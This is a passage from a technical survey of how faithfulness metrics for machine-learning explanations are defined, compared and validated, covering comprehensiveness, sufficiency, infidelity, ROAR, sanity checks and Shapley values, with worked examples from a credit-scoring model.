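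This affects what a high score means. DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as a test of whether the rationale includes everything the prediction needed. Subhash and colleagues read it as a test for false positives, which are unimportant features marked as important. But adding the nearly irrelevant D to {A, B} raises comprehensiveness from 0.60 to 0.61, so the formula doesn't penalise including such features. Subhash and colleagues' reading makes sense only if the rationale's length is fixed, because then a useless feature takes the place of a useful one.

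The two metrics can also conflict outside toy models. DeYoung and colleagues compared importance scores from gradients with scores from attention, the weights that some neural networks use to combine information from different words. On five of their seven datasets, gradients did better on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency. The gaps in sufficiency were only 0.009 to 0.015, so some may be noise, but the results did not establish which method was more faithful. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and did not favour any one metric.

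### A common form

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) try to identify exactly where such metrics disagree. They first define two metrics as *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, there are two explanations e and e′ of the same output such that one metric scores e as strictly more faithful and the other scores e′ as strictly more faithful.

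The credit model shows this for every pair of the three metrics. The table above covers sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity can be compared with both by treating the two highest-scoring features in each attribution as its rationale, as Shanklin and colleagues also do. The attribution (0, 0, 0.05, 0.01) gives {C, D}, with a sufficiency of 0.60 and a comprehensiveness of 0.06. The attribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.05, 0.01) gives {A, B}, with a sufficiency of 0.06 and a comprehensiveness of 0.60. The first attribution scores better on infidelity with single removals, but the second scores better on both other metrics. Shanklin and colleagues' proof uses a different four-feature model, in which three attributions each rank first on a different metric. A single reversal satisfies the definition, so these proofs show that the metrics can conflict, but not how often they do.

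Shanklin and colleagues then write the metrics in one form:

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν.

Here ν is a distribution over comparisons. Each comparison ω pairs the original input x with an altered input x′. The rule ℓ scores the model's response to each comparison, and 𝒜 combines the scores into one number, usually their mean. A higher result always means greater faithfulness, so metrics where lower is better have their signs flipped.

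For infidelity, ν is the evaluator's distribution of changes I, and x′ = x − I. The assessment is the negative squared error, −(s(x) − s(x′) − φ·(x − x′))², and 𝒜 is the mean. When features are removed one at a time, the attribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.05, 0.01) gets assessments of −0.09, −0.09, 0 and 0, which average to −0.045.

For comprehensiveness, ν contains a single comparison, in which x′ is the input without the rationale. The assessment is s(x) − s(x′), which is also the mean because there is only one comparison. For {A, B}, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.

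Written this way, the two metrics use the explanation at different points. Infidelity uses the same comparisons for every explanation, and the attribution matters only in the assessment. With comprehensiveness, the rationale determines which comparison the evaluator makes, so two different rationales are tested on different comparisons even though the assessment rule is the same.

Four *admissibility conditions* keep the parts separate:

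1. The choice of comparisons can depend on the input, the explanation and reference information fixed beforehand, but not on further queries to the model. Otherwise an evaluator could look for comparisons that flatter an explanation.
2. The assessment uses the model only through s(x) and s(x′), and must depend on at least one of them.
3. The combined score depends only on the distribution of assessments. When these are single numbers, raising one can never lower the total.
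4. The explanation must affect the comparisons, the assessment or both.

Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight metrics under these conditions and sort them into three groups. Some check whether importance scores predict or track changes in the output, as infidelity does. Others check whether disturbing the important features changes the output, as comprehensiveness does. The rest check whether the important features can produce the output without the others, as sufficiency does, or whether disturbing the others leaves the output unchanged. Writing the metrics in this form also makes small differences between them easy to find. One of the eight differs from a metric related to comprehensiveness mainly because its assessment ignores the direction of the change, the same alteration Subhash and colleagues make when they add absolute values.

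Once the original metric is oriented so that higher scores are better, the rebuilt metric must equal it multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Both numbers can vary with the model and the input but not with the explanation, so the rebuilt metric ranks explanations of the same output as the original did. The shared form does not guarantee a shared scale, so a score of 0.6 for one model may not mean the same as 0.6 for another. The division into parts is also not always unique, because an evaluator can sometimes move a step from the assessment into the aggregation.

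### What falls outside it

Some tests of faithfulness change the model as well as the input. In the best known, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), researchers delete the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. Shanklin and colleagues exclude ROAR because their form describes how a fixed model responds to different inputs. Model-randomisation tests fall outside this form for the same reason. As Subhash and colleagues describe them, these tests compare a trained model's explanation with that of an otherwise identical model with random weights, and a large difference is a good sign.

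The second condition rules out agreement with human highlights, which an evaluator can compute without looking at the model's output. It also rules out max-sensitivity, which compares explanations with one another. Both exclusions seem right, because the first metric measures plausibility and the second measures robustness, rather than faithfulness.

Shanklin and colleagues cover only feature attributions and rationales for single outputs, though they think a similar analysis may extend to counterfactual explanations. Written reasons would need their own treatment and have a similar problem. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two metrics for their faithfulness disagreed on about 48% of cases in one question-answering dataset.

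The most important thing the common form leaves out, though it is easier to miss, is how a model reaches its output. Suppose two programs both compute the credit model's formula. One always reads A and B, while the other reads A first and reads B only if A is absent. They give the same output for every applicant, so any metric based only on outputs will give an explanation the same score for both. But for this applicant the second program never read the court judgment, which might matter a great deal to someone disputing that judgment. Jacovi and Goldberg list among the field's unstated assumptions that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. These two programs are a counterexample.

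### An incomplete requirement or some bad metrics

Shanklin and colleagues use their reconstructions to argue that faithfulness is a common but incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation. They distinguish three reasons why metrics might disagree. People might have rival ideas of what faithfulness means, as they do with fairness. They might share an idea that is too general to apply until someone fills in the details. Or they might agree on exactly what to measure but use instruments with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues think the second explanation fits best. Everyone agrees that the explanation must be accurate about the model's behaviour, but accuracy requires a definite claim, and a rationale or a list of scores is not one. A reader could take {A, B} to mean that the refusal depended on those two facts or that they were enough for a refusal.

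Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave an earlier version of this view in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, where they called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They studied systems in which a selector picks words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received no other input. But the selector could classify the text itself and encode the result in its selection, for example by picking a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one.

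To see whether this could happen in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate classifier only the pattern of selected positions, with no words. On a dataset of news articles, it recovered the decisions of three such systems 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They point out that the predictors could have used the pattern, but that this result doesn't prove they did.

They then listed eight things that a highlighted passage might convey, including that it supports the decision, that it is sufficient for the decision and that it includes all the information behind the decision. As a remedy, they require the process behind an explanation to match what people assume when they see it. They also propose a design that guarantees that some of these readings are true. The model first classifies the full text, and the selector must then find a passage that leads the same model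 to the same answer. In the credit model, with a cut-off of 0.5, {A, B} and {A, C} would pass and {C, D} would fail.

Jacovi and Goldberg complete the requirement with facts about what readers assume, which someone would have to find out by studying readers. Shanklin and colleagues ask how an explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose would justify one reading over another. The two approaches could favour different readings if most applicants misread a notice that follows the rules exactly.

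The obvious rival view is that some of these metrics are simply wrong. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) asks which of them to trust, and proposes to score each metric F by its *diagnosticity*:

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v).

This assumes there is a fact about which explanation is more faithful. As *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) notes, researchers have no access to the true rationale behind a prediction, so they test whether a metric favours real explanations over random ones. That is a reasonable minimum requirement, but metrics that meet it can still conflict with each other.

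The credit model counts against the view that measurement error explains all the disagreement. Its whole formula is known and fits on one line, yet the metrics still disagree. Each metric is also the right one for somebody. An applicant who can clear both the missed payment and the court judgment needs to know that the refusal depends on the pair, which is what comprehensiveness rewards. An applicant who can correct only one entry needs to know that correcting A or B alone will achieve nothing, as the attribution (0, 0, 0.05, 0.01) correctly shows. An auditor who asks whether a few entries were enough to produce the high score needs sufficiency. More information about the model would not determine which of these people to serve.

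The case against rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker. Shanklin and colleagues observe that all their reconstructions judge accuracy by the model's outputs, but their second condition requires this. The condition excludes any metric based on the idea that a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal steps, and so must distinguish the two programs above. They do limit their conclusion to the kinds of metric they consider, and within those limits it seems right.

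Some faithfulness metrics can be gamed, which is a more serious flaw than being incompletely specified. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper for text classifiers that detects whether an input is an ordinary document, a rationale alone or a document with its rationale removed. It passes ordinary documents to the original model, and for the other two kinds it returns whatever confidence produces the best scores. On a set of movie reviews, with rationales taken from attention, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 achieved without it by LIME, the best-scoring explanation method.

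The inflated scores are accurate in a narrow sense, because the wrapped model's confidence does collapse when the rationale is missing. But people who want an explanation of how a model reads movie reviews don't care what it does with reviews missing a tenth of their words. In terms of the common form, the fault lies in the comparisons, and it is hard to think of a purpose they would suit. Retraining the model on cut-down texts would make such inputs familiar to it, but Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining.

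The wrapper also raises its scores by changing the model, which the common form holds fixed. Shanklin and colleagues ask how a metric ranks explanations of one output from a single model, whereas a leaderboard compares scores across models. The result of Hsia and colleagues is therefore mainly evidence against using these scores to compare systems. It is weaker evidence against using them to choose between two explanations of an unmodified model, though such a model may also behave oddly on altered text.

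The admissibility conditions would not rule out metrics like these. Infidelity with all four features removed at once satisfies every condition, yet it gives a perfect score to the attribution that assigns the outcome to the change of address. The conditions check whether a metric is well formed, not whether it is good for a given purpose.

A standard could still use the common form by requiring everyone who reports a faithfulness score to state the comparisons, the assessment and the aggregation. That would expose differences between metrics that share a name, such as whether they remove factors one at a time or together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting several metrics along with their disagreements, which also helps, but a reader who saw both rows of the table above would still have to decide which column mattered. Shanklin and colleagues apply their own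 framework to US credit-refusal notices and find grounds for some choices, but how to treat factors that act together, as A and B do, remains open. The formula can't determine whether the notice should tell a refused applicant what was enough to sink the application or what would have to change to save it, so someone has to make that choice.

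## Checking that a metric measures what it claims

A formula can give everyone the same number for the same explanation without measuring faithfulness. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a distinction from psychological testing. A test is *reliable* if it gives consistent results and *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high is reliable but not valid. A metric has to be reliable to be valid, so evaluators can rule out an unreliable one without knowing the right scores.

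Validity is much harder to establish. To confirm that a metric scores explanations of a neural network correctly, researchers would need to know the correct explanations, and if they knew those, they would have little need for an explanation method. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) call this the Challenge of Unverifiability. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which are better at identifying bad metrics than at confirming that a metric is good.

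### Agreement with other metrics

Metrics that measure the same property should rank explanation methods in a similar order. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested this for models that read documents such as receipts, forms and letters, applying 17 metrics to 13 explanation methods across four models and eight datasets. Five faithfulness metrics agreed strongly, including a version of sufficiency and *faithfulness correlation*, which removes random sets of features and correlates each set's total importance with the change in the model's output. A score based on sensitivity-n correlated moderately with these five, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity correlated with none of the others, and neither did *monotonicity*, a yes-or-no test of whether the output moves steadily in one direction as features change in order of importance.

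Both metrics failed because they couldn't tell the explanations apart in this setting, not because they captured a different idea of faithfulness. Almost every explanation failed the monotonicity test, since one small deviation is enough to fail it, and infidelity gave most methods nearly identical scores.

Earlier comparisons were less encouraging. Tomsett and colleagues found correlations of only 0.00 to 0.34 between two faithfulness metrics on an image classifier, and *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) also found that metrics disagreed. Li, Du and colleagues published the M4 benchmark in 2023 to compare attribution methods across several faithfulness metrics, kinds of data and models.

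Agreement between metrics can also be misleading. The five metrics that agreed in DocXEval all replace features with the same stand-in values. If those values disrupt the model's predictions for a reason unrelated to the quality of the explanation, all five scores could shift together.

Another problem comes from pooling results. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, provide the clearest evidence, which they gathered while testing a new metric of their own. They turn an explanation into one curve per feature, showing that feature's effect at each of its values. For a new case, they read off each curve, add the readings to a constant and compare the total with the model's actual output. The score is

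R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the model's outputs),

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They fit nothing except the constant, so a good score has to come from the curves.

In the credit model from the previous section, for example, suppose that each of the four facts is true of half the applicants, independently of the others. A missed payment then raises the score by 0.3 on average, because it adds 0.6 when there is no court judgment and nothing when there is one. A court judgment also raises the score by 0.3 on average, because it adds 0.6 only when there is no missed payment. Adding up these average effects gives an estimate that is 0.15 too high or too low for every applicant, and R² is about 0.67. Curves of average effects like these are called partial dependence plots (PDP), and Selbæk and Hammer prove that no other sum of separate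 effects can do better when features are independent. The unexplained third of the variance is therefore due to the interaction between the two facts, and switching to another additive explanation would not recover it.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) applies a similar idea to written explanations. A language model derives five predictions from an explanation, each about what an AI agent would do in a slightly edited situation. The researchers then compare these predictions with what the agent does.

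Selbæk and Hammer ran their metric on four explanation methods for each of 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. When they ranked all the scores together, their metric's correlation with another metric, faithfulness correlation, was 0.628. When they ranked the four methods within each combination and averaged the correlations, the result was 0.452. For comparison, two rankings of four methods that differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair have a correlation of 0.8.

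A made-up example shows how pooling can inflate agreement.

| | Method P | Method Q | Method R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, first metric | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Dataset 1, second metric | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Dataset 2, first metric | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dataset 2, second metric | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The two metrics rank the methods in opposite orders on both datasets, so the rank correlation within each dataset is −1. But both metrics give higher scores on the first dataset, perhaps because its model is easier to explain. This difference between the datasets raises the rank correlation over all six pairs of scores to +0.54. Someone choosing an explanation method has usually already settled on a dataset and a model, so they need the correlation within each dataset.

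Pooling can hide agreement too. Selbæk and Hammer's metric had a correlation with infidelity of only 0.120 when the results were pooled, but 0.433 within combinations. One likely reason is that infidelity is a squared error in the units of the model's output, so its scores are on different scales for a model that predicts a probability and one that predicts the strength of concrete. Saifullah and colleagues calculated their correlations across all datasets, models and methods, so pooling may have raised or lowered their figures, although they saw much the same pattern in each of their three tasks.

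### Repeatability

Tomsett and colleagues trained a classifier on small colour photographs and explained its outputs on 10,000 test images, using four attribution methods and an edge detector. Some of their metrics replace pixels in order of importance and average the resulting fall in the model's confidence. To see whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order from image to image, they used Krippendorff's α:

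α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between images and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image produces the same ranking, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and without the edge detector, which was easier to rank consistently, it was 0.37.

A low α may come from noise in the metric, but even a perfect metric would rank methods differently across images if one method were more faithful for photographs of frogs and another for photographs of trucks. In either case, a method's average score is a poor guide to how it will do on the next image.

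The best-scoring explanation method can also change with the replacement colour, which is harder to justify. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced the most important pixels with the average colour, the best method was gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the slope of the output. When they used random colours, it was SHAP. They stress that they tested only one model, so their results show only that such metrics can be unreliable. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of their reliability tests for other image metrics.

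MetaQuantus, the testing framework of Hedström and colleagues, includes a more controlled check called *noise resilience*. The tester makes small changes to the inputs or the model's weights and confirms that the predictions stay almost the same. The tester then measures how much the metric's scores change, and a large change counts against the metric.

### Telling real explanations from damaged ones

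Researchers can also create pairs of explanations in which one is clearly worse. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations in two ways. They added random noise to the curves, and they shuffled each curve's values so that they were assigned to the wrong feature values. For example, the effect of a high income might be assigned to a low one. The table shows how often the intact explanation scored better on each metric. Chance is 50%, and the noise is relative to each curve's spread.

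| Metric | Noise at half the spread | Noise at twice the spread | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R² | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 34% | 28% |

Sparseness and complexity gave the damaged explanation the better score about two-thirds of the time. Both measure how concentrated the importance scores are, and noise tends to inflate the scores of a few features relative to the rest. This is a good reason not to read a high compactness score as a sign of quality, though it isn't a fault in a measure of compactness.

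Infidelity's result for shuffled explanations is stranger. Selbæk and Hammer attribute it to infidelity mostly responding to the size of the scores, which shuffling preserves. That would explain a figure near 50%, but not one of 35%. A mismatch between the metric and the explanations may also contribute. Selbæk and Hammer calculated infidelity with small random changes to the inputs, for which the ideal attribution is a list of slopes, but their curves give contributions. For the earlier model f = x₁ − x₂ at the input (3, 1), the contributions are (3, −1). If the changes to the two inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², this correct explanation has an infidelity of 4σ². An explanation that assigns zero to both features has an infidelity of 2σ², and lower is better. This version of infidelity can therefore favour small scores, and interpolating between the points of a shuffled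 curve tends to produce smaller scores because it averages unrelated values.

Max-sensitivity does well in the table even though it measures robustness. Noise and shuffling make the curves jagged, so similar inputs get very different explanations. But reversing the sign of every importance score would make an explanation wrong without changing its max-sensitivity. Random damage alone is therefore too easy a test, and a fair test should also include smooth, systematic errors.

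Selbæk and Hammer's own metric passed, but another of their checks is a reason for caution about small differences in its scores. They built curves directly from the model's outputs, without any explanation method, and allowed each curve to be rescaled. These curves averaged an R² of 0.781, compared with 0.805 for PDP and 0.823 for SHAP. Because they scored almost as high as the explanation methods, comparisons between methods depend on small differences in R².

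### Randomised weights

Another way to produce a worthless explanation is to take it from a model that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using the model-randomisation tests mentioned earlier to randomise trained image classifiers layer by layer. If a heat map looks the same whatever the model has learned, it can't be describing what the model learned. The maps from plain gradients changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM, which highlights the image regions that matter to a late layer of the network. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when the whole network was random.

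The test's verdict can depend on how the heat maps are compared. When Adebayo and colleagues tested a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised many of the model's layers. The maps stayed similar when the comparison ignored the signs of the scores, but the correlation fell to zero almost at once when the signs were included. The verdict can also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed.

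A metric, in turn, should give poor scores to explanations that ignore the model. The edge detector in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment is a good test case because it outlines shapes without using the classifier. It scored badly when they replaced the pixels it rated most important first. When they started with the least important pixels, where a good explanation should preserve the model's confidence for longer, the edge detector got the best score of all. Edge detectors rate flat patches of colour as unimportant, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that the classifier needs.

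Hedström and colleagues require severe disruption of the input or the model to change a metric's scores markedly. However, an explanation method could describe a random network accurately, and a faithfulness score should then stay high. A cleaner test would use the trained model to score an explanation taken from a randomised one. Noise resilience and a strong reaction to disruption are also not enough, because a "metric" that reported only the model's confidence could have both without using the explanation.

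### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Many faithfulness metrics remove features, in practice by replacing them with something else. A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is unlike the images the model was trained on, so the model's confidence may fall because the picture is strange rather than because those pixels mattered. An explanation can then score well if it highlights the pixels whose removal makes the picture strangest.

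Saifullah and colleagues tried to keep altered documents from looking unfamiliar to the model. They swapped random portions of each document for several candidate replacements, such as a blank token or an average image, and kept the candidates that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that every candidate removes information, so any extra loss in performance probably comes from the altered document looking unfamiliar. But a replacement can also have little effect on performance because it removes too little information. Tomsett and colleagues point out that painting an edge with the average colour changes its contrast but leaves the edge visible.

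ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, addresses the problem more directly. Because the retrained model has seen altered images in training, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness for this reason. Hooker and colleagues introduced the test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), repeating the training five times for each explanation method and amount removed. Surprisingly, many popular methods did no better than removing features at random.

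This may be partly because retraining measures what the data contains, not what the original model used. Suppose that missed payments and court judgments always occur together, and a credit model uses only missed payments. A faithful explanation ranks missed payments first. But when that feature is removed, the retrained model uses court judgments instead. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful explanation looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy might not fall until all the redundant features were removed.

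Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another cause. Wheels might get a negative score for "car" in a particular image because they suggest "truck" even more strongly. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features, so the wheels remain, and the retrained model learns to use them because they still help tell a car from a frog. In one example, Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the features, ranking them by the size of their scores and ignoring the signs. Accuracy fell to 6% below the result of random removal, so the explanation method that had looked poor under ROAR now looked informative.

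The positions of removed pixels can give a retrained model cues to the correct answer, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. For example, if an explanation accurately marks the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the model can learn to recognise. A later test called ROAD avoids retraining and, as *H-Sets* (2026) describes, fills in the removed pixels with a linear estimate plus noise. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias related to how blurry explanations are. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists two further attempts to handle unfamiliar inputs, F-Fidelity and GOAR.

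Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked features instead of removing them, then retraining only the model's final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The result also stays closer to the model being explained, because the earlier layers don't change. But the final layer still changes, and like ROAR, the method gives one score to an explanation method as a whole, so neither can show whether the explanation given to a particular refused applicant is faithful.

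### Known answers

The closest thing to a direct test of validity is a case where researchers know the right answer because they built it in. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR this way on artificial data. When they removed uninformative features first, accuracy held steady, as it should have, until they reached the informative ones after removing 75% of the features. *XAI-Units* (2025) packages checks of explanation methods as unit tests, like the small tests programmers write for software.

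If researchers choose the rule that generates the data and then train a model on that data, the model may learn a different rule. In the earlier example, the researchers' rule could depend only on missed payments while the trained model uses only court judgments. An explanation that named court judgments would be faithful to the model but would be marked wrong. Hedström and colleagues warn that only perfect knowledge of the model provides true answers. Researchers can get that knowledge by writing the model themselves instead of training it, but such models are usually simple.

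Results from simple cases do not always hold for complex ones. Tomsett and colleagues tested simple models with known answers and found that the results did not indicate those for more complex models and datasets. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison of explanation methods, the ranking reversed between artificial and real data. PDP beat SHAP on all five artificial datasets with independent features, by an average of 0.005 in R², but SHAP beat PDP on 12 of 13 real datasets, by an average of 0.096. Their theory predicts PDP's advantage on the artificial data, because PDP is the best possible sum of separate effects only when features are independent, which they rarely are in real data.

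Artificial data can include correlated features, but the results then also depend on the kind of model. At a correlation of 0.85, Selbæk and Hammer found that rescaling PDP curves could improve the reconstruction from them by 59% for a neural network, but by only 4% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Testing only one of these models would have been misleading about the other.

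Failures on constructed models are more informative than successes. Selbæk and Hammer cite work by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues in which several widely used faithfulness metrics gave wrong scores even for transparent models with known answers. There seems little reason to trust those metrics on a large neural network. Success on a transparent model is necessary, but it does not show whether a metric will work on a model with thousands of correlated inputs.

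### Before a metric becomes a standard

A standard should first fix every setting that can change the ranking, including the replacement values and the number of features to remove at once. In the credit model, the correlation metric ranks the attribution (0, 0, 0.05, 0.01) above (0.3, 0.3, 0.05, 0.01) when the evaluator removes one feature at a time. Removing two at a time reverses the order, with correlations of −0.48 and 0.74 respectively. Saifullah and colleagues found nearly the same ranking of methods whether they removed 20%, 40% or 60% of features, so the choice may matter less in large models. Whoever proposes the standard should have to show this.

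With its settings fixed, the metric should give reliably worse scores to explanations that have had noise added, values shuffled or signs reversed, and to those from an edge detector or a randomised copy of the model. It should also recover the right order on hand-written models that include interacting and correlated features. Its proponents should report how well it agrees with other metrics for each dataset and model separately, including at least one metric that does not depend on the same replacement values. They should repeat the tests on the kind of model and data that the standard will cover, because infidelity distinguished between methods to some extent on Selbæk and Hammer's tabular data but hardly at all on DocXEval's documents.

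Faithfulness correlation has the strongest record of the metrics here, with good results on damaged explanations and strong agreement with several other metrics in DocXEval. But this record is incomplete, because those other metrics rely on the same replacements and random damage doesn't test for reversed signs. As Shanklin and colleagues observe, showing that a metric is reliable also doesn't establish that it specifies the requirement appropriately. Even if a metric passed every test, a regulator would still need a separate argument that it suits a credit-refusal notice.

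## What can be proved about explanations and what cannot be had together

Since tests can't confirm that a metric will always work, some researchers look for proofs. They list properties that every explanation should have and try to derive a method from the list. If exactly one method satisfied a list that everyone accepted, a standard could specify that method.

### The Shapley axioms

The best-known attempt is the rule from game theory that SHAP uses. It treats the model's features as players who share what they earn together. A *value function* v gives the model's output when only the features in a set S are available, so v(∅) is the output with no features and v(N) is the output with all of them. Feature i's share is φᵢ. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists four axioms:

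- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole difference, so Σφᵢ = v(N) − v(∅).
- *Missingness*: a feature that never changes the value gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every set S without i, then φᵢ = 0.
- *Symmetry*: interchangeable features get equal shares. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- *Linearity*: if v = v₁ + v₂, each feature's share is the sum of its shares under v₁ and v₂, and multiplying v by a number multiplies every share by it.

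Efficiency is the same equation that also goes by completeness and summation-to-delta. Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. It adds the features one at a time, notes how much each one raises the value, and averages over every possible order. With two features, this gives

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})].

Suppose a lender awards 10 points for a steady job, 20 for savings and another 30 for having both, so an applicant with both scores 60. If an absent feature counts as "no", the job adds 10 points when it is counted first and 40 when it is counted after savings. Its share is the average, 25. Savings add 20 or 50 points, so their share is 35, and the two shares add up to the applicant's score of 60.

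The result depends on accepting all the axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) uses three axioms and notes that, for any two of them, another rule satisfies both but violates the third. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models, and drops symmetry so that causal knowledge can affect which features get credit.

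### What to do with an absent feature

The axioms constrain how to divide v but don't determine how to compute it. As with metrics that remove features, someone has to decide what value to enter when savings are "absent". Suppose half of all applicants have both a job and savings, and the other half have neither. Three common choices give different shares for the applicant who scored 60.

| Treatment of an absent feature | Job | Savings |
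|---|---|---|
| Set it to "no" (baseline) | 25 | 35 |
| Draw it from all applicants (marginal) | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Draw it from applicants who match on the available feature (conditional) | 15 | 15 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms. The last two rows add up to 30 because the applicant scores 60 and the average applicant scores 30.

The conditional version gives equal shares because a job and savings always go together, so learning that the applicant has either one raises the expected score from 30 to 60. It would give the same shares if the lender awarded 60 points for a job and none for savings. Missingness doesn't prevent this, because savings still affect v even when the model ignores them. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that existing methods can credit features the model never uses, and says the variety of versions is "rendering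 the uniqueness result meaningless".

That is slightly overstated, since each value function still has exactly one set of Shapley values. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) makes the dependence on the value function explicit, because its uniqueness theorem starts from a fixed function that turns a list of present features into a complete input. The choice between marginal and conditional values is also a familiar one between being more faithful to the model and more faithful to the data. But there is no settled convention. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls the marginal version widely used.

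*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that, without a neutral baseline, the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses a linear model with gender as one of its features. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline, so a baseline of zero gives gender an attribution of zero for anyone whose gender the developers coded as 0. Using the mean as the baseline removes this dependence on the coding.

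A standard could fix the value function, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says is often the most consequential choice in these methods. Everyone would get the same numbers, but they could still mislead. *Null importance* (2026) points out that contributions can cancel, so a feature that adds 10 points in one order and subtracts 10 in the other gets a share of zero. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes a case in which every feature gets the same share, whatever its value. This happens, for example, when a model multiplies two independent features that average zero. At x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Raising x₁ by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the output, while raising x₂ by 0.1 adds 1.

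### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Another approach replaces scores with claims that are either true or false. A *sufficient reason* is a set of features S that guarantees the output:

f(x_S; z_S̄) = f(x) for every possible input z.

Here the features in S keep the applicant's values and all the others take their values from z. A *contrastive reason* is a set of features that can alter the output if they change:

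f(z_S; x_S̄) ≠ f(x) for at least one z.

Suppose a lender accepts people who have a job and either savings or a guarantor. It refuses an applicant who has none of the three. The missing job is a sufficient reason for the refusal, and so is the lack of both savings and a guarantor. The smallest contrastive reasons are {job, savings} and {job, guarantor}. In the public-housing case in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, the family's assets were a sufficient reason for the refusal but not a contrastive one.

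A strict guarantee can force an explanation to include almost every feature, so researchers often ask only that it hold with probability at least δ. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that the strict and relaxed versions of both kinds of reason are all cases of finding a minimal set of features S with v(S) ≥ δ. For sufficient reasons, v(S) is the probability that the output stays the same when the features in S keep their values and the rest vary. For contrastive reasons, it is the probability that the output changes when the features in S vary and the rest keep their values. The relaxed versions therefore require someone to choose how the features vary, as Shapley values do.

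The framework covers explanations of one decision (*local*) and of a model's behaviour across all inputs (*global*), and it shows why global ones can be easier to compute. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a job and at least one of savings or a guarantor. Half of all applicants have each of these, independently. The lender refuses someone who has only a job. If S, the set of features held fixed, is empty, a random applicant has a 62.5% chance of the same outcome. Adding the job to S lowers that chance to 25%, so a true fact about the applicant makes the local explanation worse. Averaged over all applicants, however, adding the job raises the chance of a matching outcome from 53% to 81%. Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when a feature is added to S.

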